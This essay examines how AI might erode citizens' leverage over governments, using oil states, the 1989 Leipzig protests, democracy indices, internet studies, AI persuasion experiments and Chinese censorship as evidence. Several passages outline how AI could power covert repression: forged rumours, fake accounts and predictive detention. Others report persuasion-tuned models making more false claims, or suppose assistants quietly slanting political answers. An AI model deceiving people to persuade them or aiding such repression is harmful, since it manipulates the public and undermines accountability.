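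If a few competing companies owned the best systems, the government would need the cooperation of their owners, executives and engineers, which would give those people leverage that most citizens lacked. Goldstein and Salib answer that voters greatly outnumber the owners, so even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could tax it heavily, regulate it, or take it over and share out the proceeds. They consider this stable in a democracy as long as a small minority produces most of the wealth. But it works only if the owners cannot buy enough political influence to prevent it, and Boix's figures on campaign contributions give some reason to worry that they could.

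Expropriation could also make the government the owner of an AI company. Governments expropriated oil companies in the 1970s, which is when, according to Andersen and Ross, oil began to obstruct democracy. According to *Book Review Roundtable Nationalizing Natural Resources*, the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi argues that weak leaders are the most likely to nationalize, because they want to consolidate their power. Voters who took over an AI company would have to make sure that they, and not just the officials acting for them, controlled it afterwards.

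The reply works best if cheap systems can do most valuable work and ordinary people own them. A government would then have to collect taxes from millions of owners, who could also vote and organize. But police can seize a data centre and keep it running, whereas they can't use a striker's ability to work. Most shareholders don't physically control their company's machines, and people who own cheap software still need chips and electricity to run it. Wide ownership would therefore protect people mainly where they controlled the hardware themselves or where courts could stop the government from taking it.

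Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution itself to spread ownership of AI, because people with money to invest could buy it. This is plausible, but a government has to agree to the redistribution first. Once most people own productive assets, they may be able to defend them, but to get those assets through redistribution, people who own nothing need a government that already listens to them.

Goldstein and Salib also imagine billions of AI agents that own themselves and sell their labour to buy energy and computing power. The state would then depend on the agents for taxes and would have to bargain with them. People would keep whatever power the law and their votes gave them, but paying taxes would add little to it.

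Schemes for sharing the wealth differ in how easily a government could reverse them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Tradable shares in AI companies would be harder to take back, since each owner would have a property right and could sell. In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested giving everyone part of a future AI system's computing power to use, sell or donate. People might find that more useful than money, but whoever ran the data centre could cut off their access.

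### When democracy comes before the money

Norway and Britain both found oil when they were already rich democracies, and both stayed democratic. Ross's 2001 estimates fit this pattern. In a country of 20 million people, a new field exporting 10 billion dollars of oil a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points within five years if the average income were 800 dollars, but by only 0.16 points if it were 8,000 dollars. Brooks and Kurtz also describe a school of thought in which resource wealth strengthens whatever kind of government is already there. On that view, new income could help preserve a democracy, since an elected government would have more to spend on its voters.

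The evidence from two poorer democracies is mixed. Guyana began producing oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that it has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics, although that is only a few years of evidence. Venezuela had elected governments for four decades while living largely on oil. After Chávez broke the strike at the state oil company, he controlled the country's main source of income and could spend much of it without going through the ordinary budget. Elections did not stop him and his successor from gradually removing the other limits on their power. Low oil prices had discredited the old parties before Chávez was elected, so too much money was not the only cause of the country's trouble.

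A democracy that expected a large income from AI could follow Norway and set rules for the money early, while the government still needed people's work and taxes. Parliament would control the money, the accounts would be public, and the government could spend only part of it each year. But Norway has tested such rules only under favourable conditions. Norwegians kept working and paying high taxes after 1971, so oil gave their government extra money without making it independent of them. AI could shrink people's taxable earnings while giving the government income to replace the lost taxes.

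Oil fields also run down, and the countries in Andersen, Hamang and Ross's study became more democratic when theirs did. A government funded by AI might see its income grow year after year, so its people could not count on the money running out.

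## East Germany in 1989 and the people a dictatorship needs to enforce its rule

A ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes still needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders. In East Germany in the autumn of 1989, enough of them held back to help bring down a forty-year-old communist dictatorship.

East Germany depended on its workers but never let them vote their rulers out. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) write in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* that roughly 2.7 million people, about a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961. The government then built the Berlin Wall and ordered soldiers to shoot anyone who tried to cross the border illegally. Borretti suggests in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, an essay on AI and political power, that surveillance and censorship kept Soviet workers from using their economic leverage together. The same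 explanation fits East Germany, whose secret police existed largely to stop people organizing.

### What the Stasi could find out

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and an estimated 189,000 informers by 1988, according to BStU, the agency that later kept its files. In a country of about 16 million people, that was one employee for every 176 inhabitants and one informer for every 85. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) says a historian had just raised the estimate of informers from 174,000. The ministry cost about 4 billion marks in 1989, between 1 and 2 percent of the state budget.

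Even this enormous staff could not listen to everyone. According to *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel 2015), a collection of essays from the Stasi archive, the Stasi could tap at most 4,000 domestic calls at once in the late 1980s, but the department responsible had only a little over 1,000 employees, including technicians. An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one employee could read 800 letters a day. That allows 36 seconds per letter in an eight-hour shift, and the archive's historians doubt that anyone could keep up that pace.

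Informers had trouble hearing criticism of the government because people could go to prison for it and were careful about what they said, especially to known supporters of the ruling party. The Stasi therefore wanted informers who did not look like supporters, but it also preferred to recruit people who believed in the cause, whom it found more reliable. About half of its informers in 1988 were party members. Fewer than 4,000 were assigned to infiltrate groups the Stasi considered hostile. In the 1980s many informers got out of the work by confessing to a friend or a pastor, which made them useless as spies.

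The Stasi still knew its active opponents quite well. In June 1989 it reported about 2,500 of them in some 160 groups, with a hard core of 60. It also told the leadership how bad the public mood was. In a secret report from November 1989, since published by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, it warned that even the regime's loyal supporters had turned critical. But it could not tell the leadership how many of the other 16 million people would join a protest, or when.

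### Leipzig on 9 October

Leipzig's protests grew out of Monday peace prayers at the Nikolaikirche, a city-centre church. They had few organizers. The BBC's *East Germany 1989* quotes an estimate that only six of the city's fifty Protestant priests were activists. The police were willing to hurt protesters. When up to 20,000 people marched on 2 October, police met them with shields, batons and dogs, according to *October 2, 1989*, a page by Runde Ecke Leipzig, the museum in the city's former Stasi building. The Los Angeles Times' *70,000 Join Protests in E. Germany* reported that police with clubs broke up a demonstration near the Gethsemane Church in East Berlin the following Sunday.

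The government meant to prevent the next march. According to Hertle's reconstruction in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, the plan called for about 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi troops and members of the factory militias. The militia members were ordinary employees who served part-time. If a crowd formed anyway, these forces were to split the march, surround the separate groups and arrest the ringleaders. Another 5,000 party members and officials had orders to argue with the protesters. A coded telegram quoted in a document from the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes a plan to send 2,000 party activists into the Nikolaikirche to take the seats as soon as it opened.

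Officials also tried to frighten people into staying at home. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, the authorities arranged a militia commander's letter in the local newspaper that left no doubt the forces were ready for violence. DW's *Peaceful protest* reports that many people expected a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. Civil rights activists handed out 30,000 leaflets asking protesters and police to stay peaceful, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*.

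The police had expected up to 50,000 demonstrators, according to Hertle, though DW quotes a figure of 30,000. More than 70,000 came. Shortly after six in the evening, they began to march around the ring road. At 6:35, Gerhard Straßenburg, the district police chief, got the interior minister's permission for his men to protect themselves instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, the senior party official in charge in Leipzig, ordered the police to act only if the marchers attacked first. He also called Egon Krenz, a member of the national leadership, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station.

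Nobody gave an order to shoot that evening, so no general refused one, and no unit mutinied. Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the authorities' will to act. But some of the enforcers had already withdrawn their support. In five militia companies, only 40 to 58 percent of the men had turned up, and the rest had stayed at home or changed sides. According to a report the next day on morale in the Leipzig police, most officers believed that police methods could no longer deal with the protests.

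West German television, which many East Germans could receive, soon spread the news. On 18 October Krenz replaced Erich Honecker as party leader. The opposition newspaper telegraph (1989) estimated that between 200,000 and 250,000 people marched in Leipzig five days later. Almost no police were present, and protesters formed a human chain to protect the Stasi building. The Wall opened on 9 November, citizens began to occupy Stasi offices in December, and East Germans voted in a free election in March 1990.

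### Beijing, four months earlier

The Chinese government had faced a similar choice that spring, when students and workers filled Tiananmen Square. It declared martial law on 20 May, but crowds surrounded the first columns of troops, talked to the soldiers and turned them back. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. A military court later sent him to prison for five years.

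After these two setbacks, the government took two weeks to bring in more units, some from distant provinces. On the night of 3 June, soldiers with rifles and tanks shot their way through the crowds. Soldiers from Xu's army, now under other officers, were among those who fired. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to a few thousand.

In *Liberty by Design*, a short book on governing a society that relies on machines, Fisher (2025) claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders. The 1989 killings in Beijing are evidence against so strong a claim. A government can replace one general who refuses, and it may need only a minority of its army to obey. Refusal works as a check on rulers when it is too widespread or too sudden for them to find replacements in time.

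In 1989 the East German leaders were poorly placed to use force against their own people. Erich Honecker, who led the country, was ill for much of the summer and could not be reached at the critical moment, and many of the militiamen lived and worked among the people they were supposed to stop. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept more than 300,000 Soviet troops in their barracks. With Soviet help, the government might have survived even though its own enforcers refused to act.

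### Why revolutions come as a surprise

Hardly anyone had predicted the fall of the East German government, even among the dissidents. The economist Timur Kuran offered an explanation in *Now Out of Never* (1991). People who dislike a government often pretend to support it, which he called preference falsification. Pretending is unpleasant, but protesting is dangerous, and it becomes less dangerous as more people do it. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of other people who must be protesting before that person will join.

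Suppose a village has ten people, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one protester and joins. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are protesting.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because she has just had a child, the first person still protests, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and the two villages would look almost identical in an opinion poll, even though only the original one has a revolution. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain riots.

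The model fits Leipzig, where the crowd more than tripled in a week and had tripled again two weeks later. But nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and afterward it is easy to find a set that fits whatever happened. Kuran accepted this and concluded that revolutions would continue to surprise people. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who studied the Leipzig marches, put more weight on what people learned from each large turnout about how many others opposed the government. In either account, people have to learn how big the crowd was, so a government that can hide or falsify the number has a powerful tool.

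### How often nonviolent campaigns succeed

Leipzig and Beijing are only two cases. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan thought the main reason was that nonviolent movements attract more people, and more kinds of people. Soldiers and police are then more likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd, and campaigns succeeded much more often when the security forces began to defect. Part of the gap may instead exist because people choose peaceful methods where they already expect the government to give way.

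The success rate has since fallen. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, though only 8 percent of violent ones had. One explanation is that campaigns have become smaller. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 percent of the country's population at its peak, but since 2010 the average has been 1.3 percent. Chenoweth also thought that movements relied too heavily on street demonstrations instead of strikes and other ways of withdrawing cooperation, and that more of them had a violent fringe. Social media helped movements gather a crowd before they had built an organization, but also made them easier to watch. Governments had also learned from each other how to divide and discredit their opponents.

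These figures leave out movements that never grew large, because the data include only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants. If a government became very good at stopping protests while they were small, there would be fewer campaigns to count, but the success rate might not fall.

Enforcers can still decide whether a ruler stays in power by refusing orders. In Bangladesh in August 2024, after police had killed hundreds of protesters, the army let Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina know that its soldiers would not enforce her curfew, and she fled the country. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit refused to shoot at protesters and joined them. The president fled, but an army colonel took his place, which shows that soldiers can remove a ruler by refusing orders without giving anyone else the power to remove the next one.

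### What AI could change

First, AI would let a state analyze all the communications it records. Fisher points out that states have been able to record communications for decades but never had enough people to analyze them all. Borretti imagines a government assigning each person an AI analyst more capable than any human one. East Germany, by contrast, had one informer for every 85 people, and most informers watched their own workplace.

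However, the Stasi already knew most of the people with very low thresholds, so better information about everyone else would have been more useful. AI might be able to use messages, travel and purchases to estimate how many people were likely to turn up on a Monday evening. With a day's warning that 70,000 were coming, the Leipzig police could have closed the roads and stopped the trains. But people who knew that machines were reading their messages would hide their opinions from them too, and many people don't know their own threshold until they see a crowd. China's use of AI in policing and censorship gives some evidence of how well such methods work.

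A government could also act before others joined. In the first village, if the police quietly detain the person whose threshold is 4, the protest stops at four people, because everyone left is waiting for at least five. Real crowds are harder to stop because several people may share a threshold. If two people have each threshold from 0 to 4, the police can detain any one of the ten and the other nine will still protest. The police would have to deal with many people at once, which takes labour.

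The Stasi called one of its methods for suppressing opposition *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Its officers ruined opponents' reputations and arranged for them to fail at work, so that they lost confidence and their groups fell apart. Officers had to study each victim's life in detail, which limited how many people they could target. An AI system could write rumours and forge letters to use against thousands of people at a time. It could also run fake accounts that made a protest look small or unpopular.

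Repression can hurt a government if people notice it. The beatings of early October came just before the largest crowd Leipzig had yet seen, and anger at them probably made many people more willing to join. AI would therefore help a government most if it made repression harder to see, for instance by delaying messages or cancelling a train ticket without giving a reason.

If a crowd formed anyway, machines could replace some of the enforcers who might refuse, and they would not stay at home as half of the militia did in Leipzig. Someone would still have to give the order. The officials in Leipzig hesitated as much as the men, partly because they could see that 8,000 unreliable men could not push 70,000 people off the road. Officials would find the order easier to give if their force were large enough and certain to obey, and easier still if the machines could disperse people without killing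 them. Refusal protects people partly because rulers expect it, so rulers might behave worse as soon as they stopped expecting it, even if they never used the machines.

### Builders and operators can refuse too

Robot police, like robot armies, would still need some people to build and maintain them, and those people could refuse. Fisher writes that AI researchers have "incredible power today" to shape the technology if they choose to use that power. One operator who switched off a network could disable far more force than one militiaman who stayed at home, so refusal might work with fewer people than before.

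But this protection is weaker than the one that worked in Leipzig. A few hundred specialists are easier to select for loyalty, pay well and watch than thousands of part-time militiamen. They may also live abroad, since a government can buy policing software as easily as it buys weapons. And they would have to refuse much earlier. The militiamen decided within days, knowing what they might have to do and to whom. An engineer improving a facial recognition system may be years and thousands of miles away from its use against a crowd, and may believe it will be used to catch thieves.

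The technicians who maintain the system could later refuse to cooperate, but they might be few enough to replace, as Venezuela's striking oil workers were. Developers could also design AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, but that would help only if the ruler could not change the design.

### Whether AI would help people organize

Protesters could use AI as well. In 1989 the Leipzig activists had to print and distribute 30,000 leaflets by hand in a country where the state controlled the presses. An AI assistant could write and translate appeals, explain a protester's legal rights or help to expose the government's fake accounts. It could also help with the problem Kuran described by letting people commit to a protest without anyone having to go first. They could promise to march if, say, 50,000 others promised too, and a computer could announce when enough had.

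Such a service would need users to trust it and each other, and surveillance can damage trust for a long time. Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring East German counties on either side of district borders, because each district's Stasi office had its own approach to recruiting informers. After reunification, people in the counties with more informers trusted strangers less and took less interest in politics. Where the density of informers was higher by a little over a third of the average density, monthly income was also 84 euros lower. Part of the harm probably came from learning that colleagues and friends had been spies, so cameras and software might do less damage. But people may find it harder to trust a stranger online who could be a machine.

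The Leipzig protesters also had churches, where they could meet without the state's permission. A movement that organized through AI would need computers and networks that the government did not control. Otherwise, the police could read the list of people who had promised to march and learn how large a crowd each was waiting for, which the Stasi never found out. Organizers could in principle use cryptography to publish the total while keeping the names secret, but people would have to believe that it worked before they signed up.

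## The internet and the decline of democracy since the mid-2000s

The Leipzig marchers relied on leaflets and West German television. When the internet spread in the 1990s, many people expected that dictatorships would no longer be able to keep such news from their citizens. Ronald Reagan had predicted in June 1989 that "the David of the microchip" would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism, and in 2000 Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. A few years later, democracy scores stopped their long rise, and by most measures they have since fallen. If the internet caused this, a digital technology has already helped to end a long period of growing freedom, before anyone has built advanced AI.

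### The Arab uprisings

The optimists seemed to be right in early 2011. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Activists posted videos of the protests that followed, the satellite channel Al Jazeera broadcast them, and Tunisia's president fled within a month. In Egypt a Google employee, Wael Ghonim, called for a protest on 25 January on a Facebook page about a young man whom police had beaten to death. People who joined the page could see how many others were angry, something Kuran thought people under a dictatorship usually cannot find out.

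The Egyptian government ordered the country's few internet providers to disconnect for about five days. The crowds kept growing, the army declined to shoot protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Facebook probably helped start the uprising, but the protesters were evidently able to continue without it.

Little of the freedom lasted. Egypt's army overthrew the country's first freely elected president in 2013. The uprisings in Libya, Syria and Yemen turned into civil wars. Tunisia held competitive elections for a decade, until its president suspended parliament in 2021. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), finds that only 2 percent of people in the Middle East and North Africa live in a democracy, all of them in Israel. Ghonim had said in 2011 that a society needed only the internet to become free. Four years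 later he said he had been wrong, and that the tool that had united Egyptians against a dictator had then torn them apart.

The best evidence that social media help people protest comes from Russia. The economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VKontakte, a network similar to Facebook, whose first users were mostly its founder's fellow students in St Petersburg. Cities that had sent more students to his university while he was there got the network earlier, for reasons that had little to do with politics. When Russians protested against election fraud in December 2011, a city with 10 percent more users was 4.6 percent more likely to have a protest, and had 19 percent more protesters. The network made protest easier to organize, but it also seems to have increased support for the government of Vladimir Putin, who is still in power.

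### What the 2026 reports found

V-Dem rates every country from 0 to 1 on an index of liberal democracy, which combines the quality of elections and freedom of speech and association with the limits that courts and legislatures place on the government. Its main rival is Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 54 countries got worse during the year and 35 improved. The two organizations' figures for the last two decades look like this:

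| Measure | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more autocratic (V-Dem) | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic (V-Dem) | 27 | 18 |
| Share of people living in democracies (V-Dem) | 50% | 26% |
| Share of people in countries rated Free (Freedom House) | 46% | 21% |
| Number of countries rated Free (Freedom House) | 87 | 88 |

India explains most of the apparent conflict between the last two rows. It has about 18 percent of the world's people, and Freedom House downgraded it from Free to Partly Free in 2021. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. If V-Dem still classed India as a democracy, about 44 percent of people would live in democracies instead of 26 percent.

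India also affects how far the averages have fallen. If every country counts equally, V-Dem's index has fallen by a tenth since its 2012 peak, to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 percent since 2003, to its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues prefer the weighted figure because democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people have it. That is reasonable for measuring how many people are free. But the weighted figure is less suited to testing whether a worldwide cause, such as the internet, is weakening democracies, because it gives India, a single case, as much weight as about 32 countries of average size.

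Both organizations report a decline in the United States, but to different degrees. V-Dem's score for the country fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about its 1965 level, and for the first time in more than 50 years V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. The largest drop was in how far Congress restrains the president. The scores for elections did not change, but V-Dem's experts reassess those only in election years, so the 2025 scores still reflect the 2024 vote. Freedom House lowered its score for the United States by 3 points to 81, the country's lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002, but still rates it Free.

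### How experts score a country, and why some scholars doubt the scores

Both indices depend on judgement. Freedom House's analysts meet to agree on each country's scores. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The report Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) explains that the analysts award between 0 and 4 points on each question. Among the 25 questions, scores for media freedom, personal expression and due process have fallen the most in twenty years, according to Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026).

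V-Dem sends questionnaires to more than 4,200 experts, and usually five to ten of them answer each question about a country in a given year. One question is whether an election was free and fair. The lowest answer is that it was fundamentally flawed, and the highest allows for some largely unintentional human error. Experts often disagree by nearly a full point on such a scale. V-Dem uses a statistical model to correct for some experts being harsher than others, but it assumes that each expert's harshness stays the same from year to year.

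In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientists Little and Meng looked at facts that any competent person would record in the same way, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy up to about 2020. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had around 2000. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their legal terms 234 times and made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases, with no clear trend over time. Governments were jailing more journalists, but the number of journalists murdered had been falling since about 2008.

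Little and Meng suggest that the experts may have become stricter or may be seeing more abuses. Phones and social media make it easier to record a beaten protester or a stuffed ballot box, and newspapers now write more about democratic decline. If so, the internet may have caused part of the apparent decline by making long-standing abuses more visible.

They accept that they can't rule out the other possibility, that leaders now weaken democracy in ways that simple counts miss. For example, a government can leave elections in place while its friends buy up the television stations. One reply, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, used only easily observed facts to predict what the expert indices ought to be. It found a decline that started later and was smaller than some of the indices suggest. Freedom House's scores fitted the recent facts worst.

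In a commentary printed in *Democracy Report 2026*, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of the report's conclusions overstated. Between 2024 and 2025 the average country's score on the liberal democracy index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and in 175 of 179 countries the change was not statistically significant. They also point out that in countries that still hold elections, the elections are on average about as clean as they were a decade ago. But freedom of expression and freedom of organization have declined, and more recently soldiers have replaced elected governments in several countries.

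Armies took power in Mali, Myanmar, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023, mostly after Little and Meng's data end. Stricter ratings by experts cannot explain these coups. Overall, the evidence supports a real but moderate decline in democracy, which affects free speech more than elections and is worst in a few very large countries. The average country is still unusually democratic by historical standards.

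### Mobile internet and trust in government

In 2021, the economists Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya published the strongest study of the internet's political effects. They combined data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for video and social media, with surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Because 3G reached some regions of a country earlier than others, they could compare regions in the same country and year, so a national recession or scandal would not distort the result.

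When a region went from no 3G to full coverage, the share of people who trusted the national government fell by roughly 6 percentage points. Phone companies might have built first in places that were already losing trust, so the economists also used the frequency of lightning strikes as a check. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the building of networks, but they should not otherwise change people's opinions of the government. The results were similar.

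Trust fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government censored the press. People with 3G were also more likely to notice real corruption, such as the offshore accounts exposed in the Panama Papers. Governments may therefore not have deserved much of the trust they lost. When citizens learn that a minister is a thief and vote against him, they are using the power that makes them free.

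In Europe, however, the votes that governing parties lost went to populists, meaning parties that claim to speak for the people against a corrupt elite. Other opposition parties gained nothing. Some populist governments have weakened courts and the press, as Viktor Orbán's did in Hungary, but many populists never win power, and others govern fairly conventionally. The study measured votes and opinions, so it is a guess that these changes lead to a loss of democracy. The results do suggest an uncomfortable imbalance, since a dictatorship that censors effectively, as China's does, can avoid the loss of citizens' trust that a democracy with an open internet suffers.

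In 2022, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and democracy. Most of the studies found only correlations, but the few that could identify causes had broadly similar results. Digital media tended to increase political participation and knowledge, particularly in autocracies and new democracies. They also tended to reduce trust and to increase polarization and support for populists, particularly in established democracies. This pattern fits both the Arab uprisings and the European elections.

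Experiments on individuals have found smaller effects. In a study of about 35,000 American users, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving had almost no effect on how polarized they were, whether they voted, or whether they thought the result was legitimate. But the experiment could not test the effect of removing the platforms from society, because the friends, journalists and politicians around those who left kept using them.

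### Other causes of the decline

The internet is unlikely to have started the decline. V-Dem's population-weighted average of democracy peaked in 2003, three years before Facebook opened to the general public and four years before the first iPhone. By then Putin had brought Russia's national television channels under control, which mattered much more than the internet in a country where most people got their news from television.

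Economic shocks have produced similar politics without the internet. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that far-right parties typically increased their vote share by about 30 percent after a financial crisis. The 2008 crisis came just as 3G was spreading, so it is easy to confuse their effects in studies that compare whole countries over time.

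Other explanations focus on political leaders. Thomas Carothers and Brendan Hartnett compared a dozen declining democracies in 2024 and doubted that voters had turned against democracy because it failed to make them richer. They put more weight on ambitious politicians and institutions too weak to stop them. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, soldiers took power during wars against jihadists. Dictators also face less Western pressure than they did in the 1990s and can now borrow from China.

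Democracy has not declined in all the countries where internet use is highest. Nearly everyone in Denmark, Sweden and Norway is online, and these countries have the highest scores in V-Dem's latest democracy ranking. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured how much more people liked their own party than its rivals in twelve rich countries over four decades. The gap grew most in the United States and shrank in six of the others, including Germany and Sweden. The internet may therefore worsen existing divisions, especially in two-party systems, but it does not seem to create them everywhere.

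The decline also poses a problem for the theory of citizen leverage. India, Turkey and Hungary still needed their workers, taxpayers and soldiers as their scores fell. Either their people were too divided to use their leverage together, or many of them did not mind what their government was doing. A defender of the theory could answer that these governments still hold elections they might lose, which is more than most rulers in history allowed. Even so, people can lose a good deal of freedom while their government still needs them.

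### Is an old partnership ending?

Some writers see these years as the start of a larger change. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, believes technical progress and liberalism used to reinforce each other. Tucker (2024) wrote that new technology could now favour authoritarian government, "ending three centuries of partnership between technological advancement and human freedom".

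The partnership was much less steady than that. Hardly anybody could vote during the first half of Tucker's three centuries. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, made slavery in the American South far more profitable, and the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Early factory machinery left British workers with little bargaining power, and trains carried troops to put down their strikes. Imported weapons helped autocrats in poorer countries stay in power.

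Radio is a closer comparison with the internet. Maja Adena and colleagues found that before 1933, when the Weimar government controlled German broadcasting, radio reduced support for the Nazis in the areas it reached. After Hitler became chancellor and took control of the stations, radio increased that support, although the technology had hardly changed in those few weeks. Tucker's warning about the future may still be right, but the history behind it suggests that a technology's effect depends heavily on who controls it.

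In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, the internet-policy writer Komaitis (2026) contrasts AI with the early internet, which was decentralized. Anyone could publish or build a service without permission, and the basic protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, treated every user alike. Large AI models need enormous amounts of data, money and specialized hardware, so a few companies control them. Komaitis admits that the internet's openness did not save democracy, because a few platforms came to dominate the network. He concludes that if even an open system could be captured, the chance that a centralized one will on balance help democracy is "effectively zero".

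That doesn't follow, because if an open design did so little to protect democracy, design may matter less than he thinks, and a closed design may do less harm. Broadcasting in the 1950s and 1960s was more centralized than the internet has ever been, with one or two television channels in many European countries, yet democracy did well in western Europe in those decades. Laws and public expectations limited what the broadcasters could do. The early internet was also less open in practice than its protocols suggest. In Egypt, a few companies switched it off when ordered to.

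Komaitis mentions open-source models as an exception, and they may be a bigger one than he allows. Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish capable models that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. But these users depend on companies that can afford to train the models and are willing to give them away, and those companies could stop. Komaitis's argument about who controls AI is stronger, and a government that wanted to influence what most people hear from AI would need to pressure only a handful of firms.

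The philosopher Bertram (2026) suggests in *Into the darkness?* that freedom may already be over. The liberal thinker Benjamin Constant held that modern liberty requires a private sphere, and Bertram thinks mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, has abolished that sphere. If freedom means that nobody can interfere with us at will, a state that can read everyone's messages is a serious threat to it even when it leaves people alone. But the threat is greatest where nobody can hold the people doing the surveillance to account. In democracies, courts and voters sometimes still can, and Bertram concedes that institutions still obstruct the leaders he fears.

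### Can AI change how people vote?

Even if people keep the vote, AI might change how they use it. The first experiments were fairly reassuring. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) collected trials in which people read political messages written by AI. Messages from GPT-3, a model released in 2020, raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by 2 to 4 percent. Later models beat political consultants in one study but did no better than ordinary people in another. Tailoring the message to the reader made no significant difference in any of three studies. Conversation looked more powerful. Three rounds of it could reduce belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20 percent, and the effect could last two months.

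Models have improved a great deal since then. In a late 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while personalizing its arguments added little. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

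In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are especially interesting because people often tell researchers they have changed their minds but don't act any differently.

Giving money is different from voting, though, and elections differ from experiments. A voter can close the chat window, and the least interested voters, who may be the easiest to persuade, are also the least likely to open one. In a general election, people also hear from both sides. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that canvassing, calls and mailings had on average no effect on which candidate people chose. An AI three times as effective as a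 canvasser may therefore still change few votes in a presidential race.

Hause Lin and colleagues found that before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had measured for television advertisements. In Canada and Poland the following year, the shifts were about 10 points. The participants had agreed to take part and talked to a bot that argued for one candidate, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. But a much smaller shift could still decide a close election if a campaign reached enough people.

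If all parties can use equally persuasive AI systems, much of the effect may cancel out, and voters might learn something from the arguments. The danger is greater if one side controls the assistants that most people consult every day. Those assistants could present the government's case slightly more favourably in millions of ordinary answers to people who weren't expecting a political argument.

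## China's use of AI in policing and censorship

China's government already decides what AI assistants may say about politics. Under a national standard issued in 2025, a company must drop any source of training data that contains more than 5 percent "illegal or undesirable" material, and must test its model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes these rules as part of a much larger system. Chinese police and censors have used AI on the public since the 2010s, long enough for researchers to look for its effects.

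### Automated censorship

Software now does much of the censoring on the Chinese internet. It scans posts, pictures and videos, and can delete banned material within seconds. The law requires platforms to censor their own users, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have a market for the censorship tools they sell to smaller companies.

People still do some of the censoring. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for censors' jobs and concluded that companies need human censors for cultural and political judgement, although better AI will probably reduce that need. A blank sheet of paper, for example, became a political statement in November 2022, and no list of banned words could have included it.

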